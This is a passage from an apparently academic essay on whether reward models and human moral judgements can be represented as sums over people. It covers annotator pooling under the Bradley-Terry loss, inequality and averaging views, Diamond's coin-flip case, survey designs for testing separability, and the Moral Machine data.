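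The KL penalty doesn't change this, because it is also an average over prompts. Suppose the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.5 for each of the first two users under (8, 8), 1 for each of them under (4, 15), and the same for the third user under both. With β = 1, the first two users contribute a total of 15 under (8, 8) and 17 under (4, 15). With β = 4, the totals are 12 and 11, so a larger penalty can reverse the ranking, but the third user's outcome can't. If nothing else constrains the model, the best probability for each response is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β). This formula applies to each prompt separately, so the best probabilities for one user's responses don't depend on how other users fare.

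*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls this property *perfect separability* when it holds for a person's priorities about how a system should behave. Changing the system's output for one input then adds or subtracts the same utility whatever the system does with other inputs. We can therefore find the utility of a complete rule by starting from any other rule and adding up the changes, one input at a time. Some ordinary views about fairness aren't separable in this way. A teacher might want an automated marker to mark two similar essays either both strictly or both leniently. Whether marking the first essay leniently is an improvement then depends on how the second is marked, so a comparison of two marks for the first essay alone has no settled answer.

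A sum is practical because it can rank models without information that the comparisons leave out. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, much as the one-to-one choices in the kidney study left a constant undetermined. Adding 20 to every reward for the third user's prompt doesn't change which model has the higher total. But it could move the third user from the bottom to the top, and so change which model scores higher under a rank-weighted objective. An objective that isn't a sum over users therefore tends to need information about how well off they are, which these comparisons don't provide.

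### Pooling annotators

Separability among the annotators is a different matter, since it concerns the people judging and not the people they judge about. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the usual training loss as

Σ n(a, b) × ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where n(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b, and the sum covers every ordered pair of options. Each annotator's judgements add their own terms to the loss, whatever other annotators think.

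With two options, minimising this loss gives the higher reward to the one most annotators prefer. With more options, it ranks them by *Borda count*, in which each annotator gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed this for rewards of unrestricted form. When every annotator compares every pair, an option's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero, so the number of wins the model predicts for a equals its actual number of wins. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank options by actual wins, and therefore by Borda count.

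Suppose five annotators rank three distributions between two people. Three annotators use the sum of ln(1 + welfare), and two use total welfare.

| | (8, 8) | (4, 15) | (2, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators' ranking | first | second | third |
| Two annotators' ranking | third | first | second |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks (4, 15) first and predicts that people choose it over (8, 8) about 58 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of the annotators prefer (8, 8). If the data left out (2, 15), which nobody would choose over (4, 15), the reward would favour (8, 8). Every annotator judges separably across persons, and adding a bystander to all three options would change nothing. An auditor who finds that retraining has reversed a reward's ranking of two distributions should first check which other options were in the data.

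Ge and colleagues define a separability axiom for annotators, whom they call voters. If two groups of voters each produce the same ranking of the options, the merged group must also produce that ranking. The Borda count satisfies this axiom because an option's points in the merged group are the sum of its points in the two groups. If (4, 15) has more points than (8, 8) in each group, it has more in the merged group.

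The Bradley-Terry fit can lose this property when groups judge different comparisons in different numbers, as often happens in practice. In this example, nobody compares a with b directly:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chosen over c | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| b chosen over c | 80 of 100 (80%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 91 of 120 (76%) |

A reward model fitted to either group's judgements alone gives *a* the highest reward, then *b*, then *c*. A model fitted to both groups' judgements together gives *b* the highest reward, because most judgements about *a* come from the group less inclined to choose it over *c*, while most judgements about *b* come from the group that favours it more.

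Voting rules differ in whether they preserve agreement between groups when the groups merge. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. Ge and colleagues construct a group of five voters and a group of three for which this rule gives the same first and second options, but when the groups merge, the second option takes first place. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees least often with voters' pairwise preferences. The number of disagreements in the merged group is the sum of the numbers in the two groups, so a ranking that is best for each group separately is also best for them together.

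An and colleagues design training losses that approximate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. For a chosen option a and a rejected option b, their Kemeny loss is 1 / (1 + exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ)). As τ shrinks towards zero, this approaches a penalty of 1 for ranking the pair wrongly and 0 for ranking it correctly. In the example with five annotators, both rules put (8, 8) first. The choice of loss can therefore affect which distribution wins, but it doesn't determine whether the reward can respond to a bystander. The experiments in *Differential Voting* use artificial preferences over five to nine options, with an independently adjustable score for each, so they do not show how the losses would work in a large language model.

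Xiao and colleagues propose a smaller change: replacing the annotators' separate choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the usual loss, which makes the fitted reward follow the Copeland rule. They also point out that usually only one annotator labels each comparison, so the labels are already all-or-nothing. An auditor may then have no repeated judgements from which to measure disagreement.

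Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can rank option b above option a even when every annotator prefers a. In their construction, the two options have almost identical features, so misordering them adds very little to the loss, and disagreements about other options determine the weights. An and colleagues list the Bradley-Terry loss as respecting unanimity, but this does not hold in general when the reward is restricted to linear functions.

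Nasipuri and colleagues measured the problem on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed about 17.5 per cent of the majority and unanimous preferences that the researchers wanted it to respect, compared with 1.4 per cent for the linear part of their own method. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2 and 0.4 per cent. Their method used these same preferences in fitting, so the rates don't establish how well either reward would do on new statements.

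Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking could be produced by some linear reward, an assumption that Nasipuri and colleagues do not need. If the features were the welfare levels of the people affected, this assumption would rule out background reversals in every voter's judgement before any judgements were pooled.

Finally, pooling annotators' choices can create a background reversal that no individual annotator shows. Suppose half of the annotators choose as in the earlier product example, picking (8, 8) over (4, 15) 73 per cent of the time beside a bystander at 0 and 88 per cent beside a bystander at 1. The other half pick (8, 8) 20 per cent of the time, whatever the bystander's level. The pooled share picking (8, 8) rises from 47 to 54 per cent, so the pooled favourite changes even though no annotator's more frequent choice does. An auditor who finds a reversal in a pooled reward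 should check individual annotators' choices before attributing the reversal to them.

### An audit checklist

The last row of the table concerns the annotators. The others concern the people whom the system's responses affect.

| Place | Question to ask | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the comparisons | Did annotators read how unaffected people fare, and did this vary? | Bystanders are missing, or their situation is the same throughout |
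| Learned representation | Does changing only the bystander change the reward? | Both options keep the same rewards, across several paraphrases |
| Fitted reward | Does the gap between two options depend on the bystander? | Both rewards change, but always by the same amount |
| Linear final layer | Does each feature describe one person alone? | The feature differences for a known reversal add up to zero |
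| Training objective | Do prompts come from different users, and does any term combine several users' results? | The code averages over prompts, and a constant added to one user's rewards never changes which model scores higher |
| KL penalty | Does the code compute it separately for each prompt? | The penalty for one user's prompts doesn't depend on other users' rewards |
| Pooling of annotators | Did all groups of annotators judge the same comparisons, and which voting rule does the loss follow? | The ranking changes when a third option leaves the data, or when groups that agree separately are fitted together |

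## Judgements that no sum over people can represent

An audit can show that a reward ignores bystanders, but whether that is a defect depends on the judgements developers want the reward to capture. If those judgements contain even one background reversal, no sum over people can represent them, and collecting more judgements won't change that.

### Why one reversal is enough

Suppose a judge compares two ways of treating a group, a and b, first with everyone else in situation x and then with everyone else in situation y. Her verdict changes:

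(a, x) is better than (b, x), but (b, y) is better than (a, y).

Suppose also that some sum over people represents both judgements. Write A(a) for the total of the group members' terms under a, and B(x) for the total of everyone else's terms in situation x. Then

A(a) + B(x) > A(b) + B(x), so A(a) > A(b)

A(b) + B(y) > A(a) + B(y), so A(b) > A(a).

These can't both be true, so no such sum exists. In the running example, a is (8, 8), b is (4, 15), and the background is a third person at 0 or at 20. To match the rank-weighted judgements, v₁(8) + v₂(8) would have to be both larger and smaller than v₁(4) + v₂(15).

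Debreu's theorem requires continuity, a complete ordering and at least three people to show that a sum exists. Two judgements about four outcomes can be enough to rule out any such sum, even if the judge has no view about anything else.

More data cannot remove the contradiction, because the two judgements stay in the data set. If a perfectly consistent judge sees the third person at 0 in half of the comparisons and at 20 in the other half, a sum that ranks either option higher matches half of the judgements. If the third person is at 0 in 95 per cent of the comparisons, a sum can match 95 per cent of them. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the judgements are separable.

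More flexible terms don't help either. Each person's term could be a large neural network with that person's welfare, age and medical history as inputs, and A(a) would still be a single number that has to be both above and below A(b). The proof holds however much the members of the group interact, since it relies only on adding the group's contribution to the background's.

Changing the link function, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability, does not help either. Under a sum, the difference is A(a) − A(b) against both backgrounds, so every link function gives the same probability for both. A sum can at best predict an average, like the network that had lost the third person's level.

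The proof applies only if each term depends on one person alone and the bystanders are unaffected. A rank-weighted sum has one term per person, but each term includes that person's rank, which depends on everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Marcus Fleming, who first proved a separability theorem of this kind, and Harsanyi both stressed that someone whose income stays the same can still be affected if relative income matters to their welfare. A reversal in a table of incomes may therefore disappear once the table lists welfare instead.

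Some sets of judgements rule out every sum without containing a reversal. Each comparison can be written with the higher-ranked outcome on the left and the lower-ranked one on the right, with ties either way round. If each person then has the same levels equally often on both sides, any sum over people gives the two sides equal totals. But if at least one comparison is not a tie, the left total must also be greater, so no sum can represent the judgements. The two ties and one strict ranking used earlier to show that no sum represents the two-person score w₁ + w₂ + w₁w₂² form such a set, even though both people are affected in every comparison.

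An auditor can search for such sets by computer, using the test that Nasipuri and colleagues give for linear rewards. The auditor defines one feature for each combination of a person and a level, equal to 1 when that person is at that level and 0 otherwise. The linear rewards on these features are exactly the sums over people, so if no linear reward fits the judgements, no sum over people does either.

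### Concern with inequality

A judge who objects to inequality itself, and not only to low welfare, has to compare people with one another. Rank-weighted sums are a standard way to do this, and almost all of them produce reversals.

Suppose a score for three people is a weighted sum, with positive weights α for the worst off, β for the middle and γ for the best off. Now suppose an exchange between two of them raises the worse off and lowers the better off, without changing anyone's rank. The score rises if the loss per unit gained is less than the worse-off person's weight divided by the better-off person's. That ratio depends on where the third person ranks.

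| Third person's rank | Weights of the other two | Largest acceptable loss per unit gained | With weights 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst off | β, γ | β/γ | 2 |
| Middle | α, γ | α/γ | 3 |
| Best off | α, β | α/β | 1.5 |

The exchange in the running example involves a loss of 1.75 units for each unit gained, which is acceptable when the limit is 2 but not when it is 1.5. The three limits are equal only if the three weights are equal. With any other weights, the judgement reverses for an exchange whose loss per unit gained lies between two of the limits. No sum over people can represent that reversal, so total welfare is the only rank-weighted sum with positive weights that is also a sum over people. The argument extends to larger groups.

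Some familiar statistics can be written as rank-weighted sums. The Gini coefficient measures inequality as half the average gap between pairs of people, divided by average welfare. Multiplying average welfare by one minus the Gini coefficient gives an average adjusted for inequality. For three people, nine times this figure is the rank-weighted sum with weights 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. The sum is higher for (8, 8) than for (4, 15) when the third person is at 0 (32 against 27), but lower when the third person is at 20 (84 against 85).

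Two people are enough for a reversal if the judge would sometimes make one person worse off for the sake of equality, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Suppose she scores an outcome by total welfare minus twice the gap between the two people. Raising the first person from 0 to 5 improves the score from −5 to 10 if the second person is at 5, but lowers it from 0 to −5 if the second person is at 0. In a sum over people, the first person's term would have to be both higher and lower at 5 than at 0.

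Other judges object to inequality only between people who have some relationship, such as trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. Tarsney and colleagues describe this as a relational egalitarian view. Suppose Ann works with Ben, and Ben works with Cat, but Ann and Cat have no relationship. The score is total welfare minus half the welfare gap between each pair of colleagues. We compare giving Ann and Ben (6, 6) with giving them (4, 10).

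| Cat's level | Score with (6, 6) | Score with (4, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 25 | 26 |

Cat's level changes how we should treat Ann and Ben, even though Ann has no relationship with her. If working relationships divided people into closed groups, a sum with one term per group could represent the view. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that morally significant relationships are not generally transitive, so they don't divide people into such groups.

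### Average welfare

Adding a person with welfare 5 to ten people with welfare 3 raises the average from 3 to 3.18. Adding the same person to ten people with welfare 8 lowers the average from 8 to 7.73. Someone who judges by average welfare therefore thinks the first addition is good and the second is bad.

Suppose a sum over people represented these judgements, with a term t(w) for each person who exists. The ten people contribute the same amount whether or not the newcomer exists, so their terms cancel. The first judgement requires t(5) to be positive, but the second requires it to be negative.

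We can write the average with one term per person, as w₁/n + … + wₙ/n, but each term depends on n, the number of people, so the average is not a sum over people. The difference is easy to miss in code, because a network that scores people one at a time may either add the scores or take their mean, and both methods rank groups of equal size the same way. If groups vary in size, only adding the scores gives a sum over people.

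The background can also determine which of two additions is better, as it did earlier between one person at 6 and two at 5. It can even make adding a bad life rank above adding good ones. Tarsney and colleagues consider ten people at 10, to whom we could add either one person at −1 or two people at 1. The average would be 9 in the first case and 8.5 in the second, so averaging ranks adding the person at −1 higher.

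A compromise is to take the average within each generation and add up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues report that macroeconomists and climate economists often use formulas like this, partly for convenience. The result is a sum over generations but not over people, so whether adding a person is an improvement can still depend on how well off that person's contemporaries are.

In one of their examples, two people with welfare levels of 31 and 21 are born in the first period, and one with 11 is born in the second. Average welfare is 26 in the first period and 11 in the second, for a total of 37. If everyone loses one unit and the second person is born in the second period instead, the averages become 30 and 15. Their total rises to 45, although all three people are worse off. No sum over people could rank this change as an improvement if its terms increased with welfare and did not depend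 on when people are born.

### Balance between groups

Suppose a committee has two places, and people from a northern town and a southern town want them. A judge thinks the second place should go to whichever town lacks the first:

- If a northerner has the first place, (north, south) is better than (north, north).
- If a southerner has the first place, (south, north) is better than (south, south).

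A score that adds a value for each place cannot represent both judgements. The first place contributes equally to both sides of each comparison, so only the second place can make a difference. The first judgement requires a southerner to be worth more than a northerner in the second place, and the second judgement requires a southerner to be worth less. Computer scientists call this pattern *exclusive or*, a standard example of something that a weighted sum of inputs cannot represent.

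A sum over the candidates fails too. Suppose a northerner and a southerner are candidates for the first place, and another northerner and southerner are candidates for the second. Filling the second place doesn't affect the first two candidates, but the judge's choice depends on which of them has the first place. All four might benefit equally from a place, so more detailed information about their welfare wouldn't resolve the contradiction.

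One repair is to give each town its own term. If the score is the square root of the number of northern members plus the square root of the number of southern members, a two-person committee scores 2 if it is mixed and 1.41 if both members come from the same town. This score is a sum over towns, and each member's contribution depends on how many others come from the same town.

The repair works for only one way of grouping people. If the judge also wants a balance of women and men, the choice between a southern man and a southern woman depends on whether the northern member is a man or a woman. No sum over towns can represent that dependence, however complicated each town's term is.

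### Diamond's coin flip

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond raised a different kind of case against Harsanyi's argument, one with no bystander. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, and it would be equally good for either to have it. Many people still think it better to flip a fair coin than to give the good outright to either of them, because the flip gives both a fair chance.

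No reward for final outcomes can produce this preference if we rank policies by expected reward. Let r(Ann) be the reward when Ann ends up with the good and r(Bob) the reward when Bob does. The expected reward of the flip is

½ r(Ann) + ½ r(Bob),

and an average cannot be greater than both of the numbers that go into it. Giving the good outright to the person with the higher reward is always at least as good as flipping. The proof assumes nothing about how r is built, so it applies to a neural network that sees the whole allocation as much as to a sum over people.

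Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, extend the point beyond expected reward to any "thoroughly ex post" theory, meaning one that first values each outcome without regard to its probability and then combines the values. The extension relies on statewise dominance, as does Harsanyi's argument. If Ann's having the good is at least as good as Bob's having it, then giving it to her outright leads to at least as good an outcome as the flip does, whichever way the coin lands.

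Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, call principles such as utilitarianism consequentialist, meaning that only the consequences of a decision matter. Diamond's judge also cares how those consequences came about.

A sum over people can still represent her preference if each person's term depends on their chance of getting the good. For a person with chance p, let the term be 3p − p². Giving the good outright scores 2 for the person who gets it and 0 for the other. The flip scores 1.25 for each, or 2.5 in total. So Diamond's case is evidence against maximising expected reward over final allocations, but not against separability across persons.

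Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, derive a family of scores that includes this one. They assume that each individual follows expected utility theory, but they replace the independence axiom for society with two other axioms. Under *mixture symmetry*, if two prospects are equally good, a gamble between them stays exactly as good when their probabilities are swapped, for example from ⅓ and ⅔ to ⅔ and ⅓. Under *randomization preference*, an even chance of two equally good prospects is better than either if one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second.

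Together with Pareto and continuity conditions, these axioms imply that society ranks prospects by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The function must increase with each person's utility, and it must curve so that evening out chances between equally good prospects is an improvement. Some of these functions are sums over people, like the one with terms 3p − p², but others aren't, like Broome's score, which adds the products of each pair of utilities and meets these requirements if everyone's utility is positive. Under Broome's score, a bystander's utility can reverse the ranking of (8, 8) and (4, 15).

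Bradley and Stefánsson look for the explanation in individuals' own attitudes to risk. If each patient values a half chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a kidney, adding up these values can favour the flip. For instance, if a kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance is worth 0.6, the flip is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney outright is worth 1. Bradley and Stefánsson find that few theories of risk support this explanation well. The most widely defended alternatives to expected utility theory weight a gamble's better and worse results differently, and they can explain a preference for the flip only under special assumptions about how individuals' attitudes relate to society's. Bradley and Stefánsson favour a theory in which people and society can value chances themselves.

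Scores based on chances create a problem once the coin has been flipped. Suppose it lands in Ann's favour but nobody has handed over the good yet. Someone who looks only at the remaining chances faces the original choice again, between giving the good to Ann outright and flipping a coin, so she prefers to flip again. To stop, she has to take into account that Bob has already had his chance.

The usual reply to Diamond, which Bradley and Stefánsson attribute to Broome among others, is to include such facts in the description of the outcome. "Bob loses a fair draw" and "Bob is passed over without a draw" then count as different outcomes. Suppose being passed over without a draw lowers the loser's welfare by 0.2 units. Total welfare is then 1 after a flip and 0.8 if Ann gets the good outright, so expected total welfare is higher with the flip. A sum over people, maximised in expectation, can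 therefore represent the judgement.

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that accommodating Diamond's insight requires distinguishing outcomes carefully, but they object that this doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether we can do so without contradiction. One difficulty is that expected utility theory normally ranks every gamble over the outcomes it recognises. One such gamble gives "Ann wins a fair draw" for certain, but a draw that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. The reply also needs to limit what can go into a description, because otherwise any pattern of choices would fit the theory.

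A reward model can represent the preference for a coin flip if evaluators compare whole responses, because it can give the highest reward to a response that recommends one. If developers reward only the final allocation, a system gets no extra reward for randomising.

The KL penalty might still make the system randomise, but that has nothing to do with fairness. If both allocations have the same reward and nothing else constrains the model, training keeps the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gave the good to Ann 90 per cent of the time, the trained model would too.

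### Reversals and probability shifts

Probability shifts are a smaller problem for sums than reversals are. Suppose the reward for saving n lives is ln(1 + n). Under the Bradley-Terry model, people then choose to save n lives over m lives with odds of (1 + n) to (1 + m).

| Choice | Odds | Probability of choosing the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives or 1 | 3 to 2 | 0.60 |
| 102 lives or 101 | 103 to 102 | 0.502 |

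The second choice is the same as the first, except that a hundred more people survive either way. People still choose the larger number more often than the smaller, so this is a probability shift. A sum that gives each life the same positive value k ranks every pair of numbers correctly. But it makes the log-odds equal to k in both rows, so it must predict the same probability for both, although the observed probabilities differ. Fitted to equally many observations of each choice, it would predict about 0.55 for both.

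As with a reversal, neither more data nor a different link function removes the error. But here the model gives both probabilities exactly if we add up the lives first and then apply ln(1 + n) to the total. This kind of repair cannot work for a reversal, because applying an increasing function to the totals does not change their order.

Probability shifts matter because developers use rewards to choose between risky actions as well as certain ones. Suppose one action saves two people for certain and another has an even chance of saving five people or nobody. With the reward ln(1 + n), where n is the number of people who survive, the expected rewards are 1.10 and 0.90, so the certain rescue is better. If a hundred other people survive in any case, the expected rewards are 4.635 and 4.639, so the gamble is better. Adding these unaffected people reverses the choice between the two actions, although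 it never changes the ranking of certain outcomes. With a sum that gives each life a fixed value k, the gamble is better in both cases, because it adds 2.5k in expectation and the certain rescue adds 2k.

Neither reward necessarily reflects what the evaluators would say about the gamble, for the same reason as with the average-utility rewards discussed earlier.

### What a sum can represent

Some judgements that seem to involve comparisons or interactions between people are compatible with a sum, and aversion to inequality can be one of them. Bradley and Stefánsson define the *equality equivalent* of a distribution as the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and they call a judge inequality averse if this level is below the average. The sum of square roots meets their definition. It scores (4, 16) at 2 + 4 = 6, the same as (9, 9), so the equality equivalent is 9 although the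 average is 10. A survey could therefore find strong aversion to inequality but no evidence against a sum over people.

Priority for the worse off can also be much stronger than square roots give. If each person with positive welfare w contributes −1/w to the total, raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, while raising one other person from 2 to any higher level adds less than 0.5. Square roots, logarithms and −1/w all fail for some negative levels of welfare, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention 1 − e^(−w), which gives priority to the worse off and works for negative levels too.

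A sum over people can reflect how many fall below a poverty line, with a term of −1 for each person below it and 0 for everyone else. It can also reflect how hard someone has worked or how ill they have been, because these are facts about one person. It cannot represent a bonus for being the hardest worker in the group, because that depends on how hard the others worked.

A judge who is reluctant to add people with only moderately good lives may be using a critical level rather than averaging. Such a judge sums how far each person's welfare is above or below that level, so with a critical level of 6, adding someone at 5 always lowers the total. To distinguish this judge from one who goes by average welfare, we have to change the welfare of the existing people, because only the averaging judge's verdict on the newcomer depends on it.

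When all welfare levels are positive, their product ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. It can therefore produce probability shifts, but never a background reversal between outcomes that are certain. This holds even though how much the product rises when one person's welfare rises depends on everyone else's welfare. Raising Ann from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the product when Ben is at 3, and 30 when Ben is at 30.

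## Testing whether people's judgements are separable

Researchers can test whether people judge separably by changing only the situation of people the choice doesn't affect and seeing whether judges still favour the same option. Asking judges how much inequality bothers them won't show this, because a sum over people can also favour equality.

### The procedure

Here is a version for the running example, in which the numbers are three patients' years of good health.

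1. Choose two options that benefit different people, such as (8, 8) and (4, 15).
2. Add a third patient who gets the same under both options, and write several versions of the question that differ only in that patient's level. Include a level between those of the other two patients, since some rules reverse only when the bystander is in the middle.
3. State the third patient's level under each option, and say that the choice does not change it.
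4. Give each participant a version at random. Also randomise which option comes first and which of several wordings the participant reads.
5. Compare the share of participants who choose (8, 8) in each version.

Randomising the order of the options keeps order effects from distorting the comparison. Suppose participants have no preference between the options and pick whichever comes first 55 per cent of the time. If (8, 8) comes first beside a patient at 0 and second beside a patient at 20, the shares choosing it are 55 and 45 per cent, which looks like a reversal of preference. With random order, both shares are 50 per cent.

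Participants may also give the same answer in every version because they paid no attention to the third patient. Cousins and colleagues describe how people who choose between kidney patients often simplify the task, for example by noting only whether a patient has any dependents. If someone skips everything that is the same under both options, her judgements will look separable even if she would care about the third patient on reflection. A question at the end about the third patient's level identifies participants who missed it.

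Whether a reversal appears depends on the options. Suppose a judge who follows the rank-weighted sum compares (8, 8) with (4, x). With the third patient at 0, the scores are 24 and 8 + x, so the options tie at x = 16. With the third patient at 20, the scores are 60 and 32 + 2x, so they tie at x = 14. This judge reverses if x is between 14 and 16, but at x = 12 or x = 18 she favours the same option both times. A pilot study can try several values of x to find where opinion is evenly divided. The main test should then use new participants, because the most striking of many pilot results is likely to be partly due to luck.

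A reversal requires one rate above 50 per cent and one below. Rates of 90 and 60 per cent, for example, are not a reversal because both favour the same option.

| Result | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|
| The rates are nearly equal | This background has little effect on this pair of options |
| The rates differ, but on the same side of one half | A probability shift, which conflicts with a Bradley-Terry reward that is a sum over people |
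| One rate is clearly above one half and the other clearly below | A background reversal, which conflicts with every sum over people |

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the true rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and different people answer each version. The usual approximation for the number of answers per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With these rates, n = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170.

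That is enough to show that the rates differ, but not to show a reversal. If 170 people answer each version and the observed rates match the true ones, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.53 to 0.67 and from about 0.38 to 0.52. The second interval includes one half, so the result could still be a mere probability shift. With the same error rates, it takes about 190 answers to show that 0.60 is above one half and about 780 to show that 0.45 is below it. With those sample sizes, each check has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, so there is only a 64 per cent chance that both do.

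Adjusting x until the rates are equally far above and below one half reduces the number of answers needed. If the rates are 0.575 and 0.425, the gap is still 15 points, but each check needs only about 350 answers.

Claiming that a background makes no difference also takes a large sample. A small test will usually find no significant difference even if one exists. To estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points, we need about 770 answers per version.

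### Noise, unstable answers and disagreement

Some people would change their answer if they were asked the same question again. To measure this, we can ask each participant about both backgrounds and repeat one of the questions word for word, with unrelated questions in between. Suppose 100 people answer as follows.

| | Choose (8, 8) beside 20 | Choose (4, 15) beside 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
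| Choose (8, 8) beside 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Choose (4, 15) beside 0 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

If the background made no difference, about as many people would switch in one direction as in the other. Here 20 switch from (8, 8) to (4, 15) and only 5 switch the other way. If 10 per cent of participants also change their answer to the repeated question, about half in each direction, then instability can account for about 5 switches in each direction, but not for the other 15 switches to (4, 15).

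With this pattern of switching, about 85 people who each answer both versions give the same statistical power as 340 people who each answer one. But people who answer both may notice what has changed and try to be consistent, so it is worth running the test both ways.

Random slips make a real effect harder to find, but they don't create reversals. If 10 per cent of answers are the opposite of what the participant meant, true rates of 0.60 and 0.45 become 0.58 and 0.46. Both move closer to one half without crossing it. The sample needed to tell them apart rises from about 170 to about 270 per version.

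Disagreement between judges is a more serious problem. As the section on pooling annotators showed, a pooled reversal can occur even though no annotator's favoured option changes. Pooling can also hide reversals. If half of the judges switch from (8, 8) to (4, 15) and the other half switch the other way, the pooled rate is 50 per cent beside both backgrounds, although every judge has reversed. The table of individual answers would show this, because every judge would be in one of the two switching cells.

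To establish that a particular judge has a reversal, we need repeated answers from that judge. Suppose she chooses (8, 8) in nine of ten trials beside a patient at 0, and in one of ten beside a patient at 20. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because someone answering at random would produce a result at least as extreme in the predicted direction about 1 per cent of the time for each background.

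The same procedure works for a language model acting as a judge, but repeated answers to one prompt shouldn't be counted as separate judges. A thousand answers give a precise estimate of how the model responds to that wording, but they don't show whether another wording would change the result. The number of independently written wordings therefore matters more than the number of answers to each.

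### The Moral Machine as a test

Agrawal and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to look for judgements that an additive model fails to predict. They fitted models to part of the 15.2 million decisions about pedestrians and measured how often each model predicted the choices in dilemmas they had held back.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sum of a value for each character | 0.719 |
| The same sum with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 0.756 |
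| Final model, with many further features | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Looking up the most common answer to each dilemma | 0.804 |

The last row is a rough ceiling, since no model can predict everyone's answers when participants disagree about the same dilemma. This ceiling is slightly too high because the lookup used the same answers it was predicting.

The sum falls 8.5 points short of that ceiling, but this gap is weak evidence against separability. The two penalties recover 3.7 of those points, and they concern the car's path and the traffic signal, not how people's situations interact. Accuracy also doesn't measure shifts in probability that leave the more common choice unchanged. If the share who save a girl falls from 64 to 52 per cent when someone joins each side, the best guess is still that a participant will save her.

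Agrawal and colleagues looked for more specific failures by comparing the simple model's predictions with those of the neural network, which had learned from the whole range of dilemmas. Comparing the simple model directly with the data can mislead, because the data can be wrong. In the dilemma where its prediction was furthest from the data, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did, and the neural network predicted 17 per cent for this one. Sampling error can't explain such a gap, so something probably went wrong in collecting or recording the answers. The researchers then used new participants to test the patterns they had found.

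One of these experiments comes close to testing separability. Participants chose between saving a child and saving an old adult, or between the same two people with an ordinary adult added to each side. The researchers varied the sex of the characters, which side the car was heading for, and whether the child's side was crossing legally, illegally or where there was no signal. That made twelve comparisons, with 489 answers to each version of each dilemma.

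They predicted that adding the adults would matter only if the child's side was crossing illegally. Three of the four shifts they predicted were significant, but so was one shift among the eight comparisons where they predicted none. With eight true nulls and a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false positive is roughly one in three, so that exception isn't surprising.

The sizes of the shifts are less consistent than the count suggests. This table shows the absolute change in the share saving the child's side, in percentage points, first for male characters and then for female characters.

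| Child's side | Car heading for the child's side | Car heading for the old adult's side |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing legally | 6, 4 | 1, 1 |
| No signal | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Crossing illegally | 7, 5 | 6, 8 |

When the car is heading for the old adult, the shift is clearly larger if the child is crossing illegally. When the car is heading for the child, the shift is about the same size whether the child is crossing legally or illegally. Only one of these last two shifts is statistically significant, but a direct comparison would probably find no difference between them.

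The experiment's published table and text also disagree about the direction of the shifts. In the table, participants save the child's side more often when the adults are present, but the text describes the opposite. The table's column headings are probably the wrong way round, because the original Moral Machine data match the text. In those data, when the choice is between a boy and an old man and the car is heading for the boy, who is crossing illegally, the share saving the boy's side falls from 64 to 52 per cent when an adult joins each side.

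All of these rates stay above one half, so the changes are probability shifts rather than reversals. The lowest rate is 64 per cent in the experiment and 52 per cent in the original data. The original data also contain smaller shifts. With no signal and the car heading for the boy, the share falls from 83 to 80 per cent, far more than sampling error would produce with over 25,000 answers.

Like the two women in the earlier example, the added adults are not strictly unaffected. When there is a signal, they are not interchangeable either, because one side crosses legally and the other illegally. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants excuse children who cross illegally but hold adults responsible. Their predicted pattern would fit a penalty that applies once to any side with an adult crossing illegally, however many adults it has. Adding an adult to a child who is crossing illegally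 triggers the penalty, but adding one to an old adult who is crossing illegally changes nothing, because that side already has it. On this explanation, the shift depends on who is to blame and has little to do with how well off anyone is.

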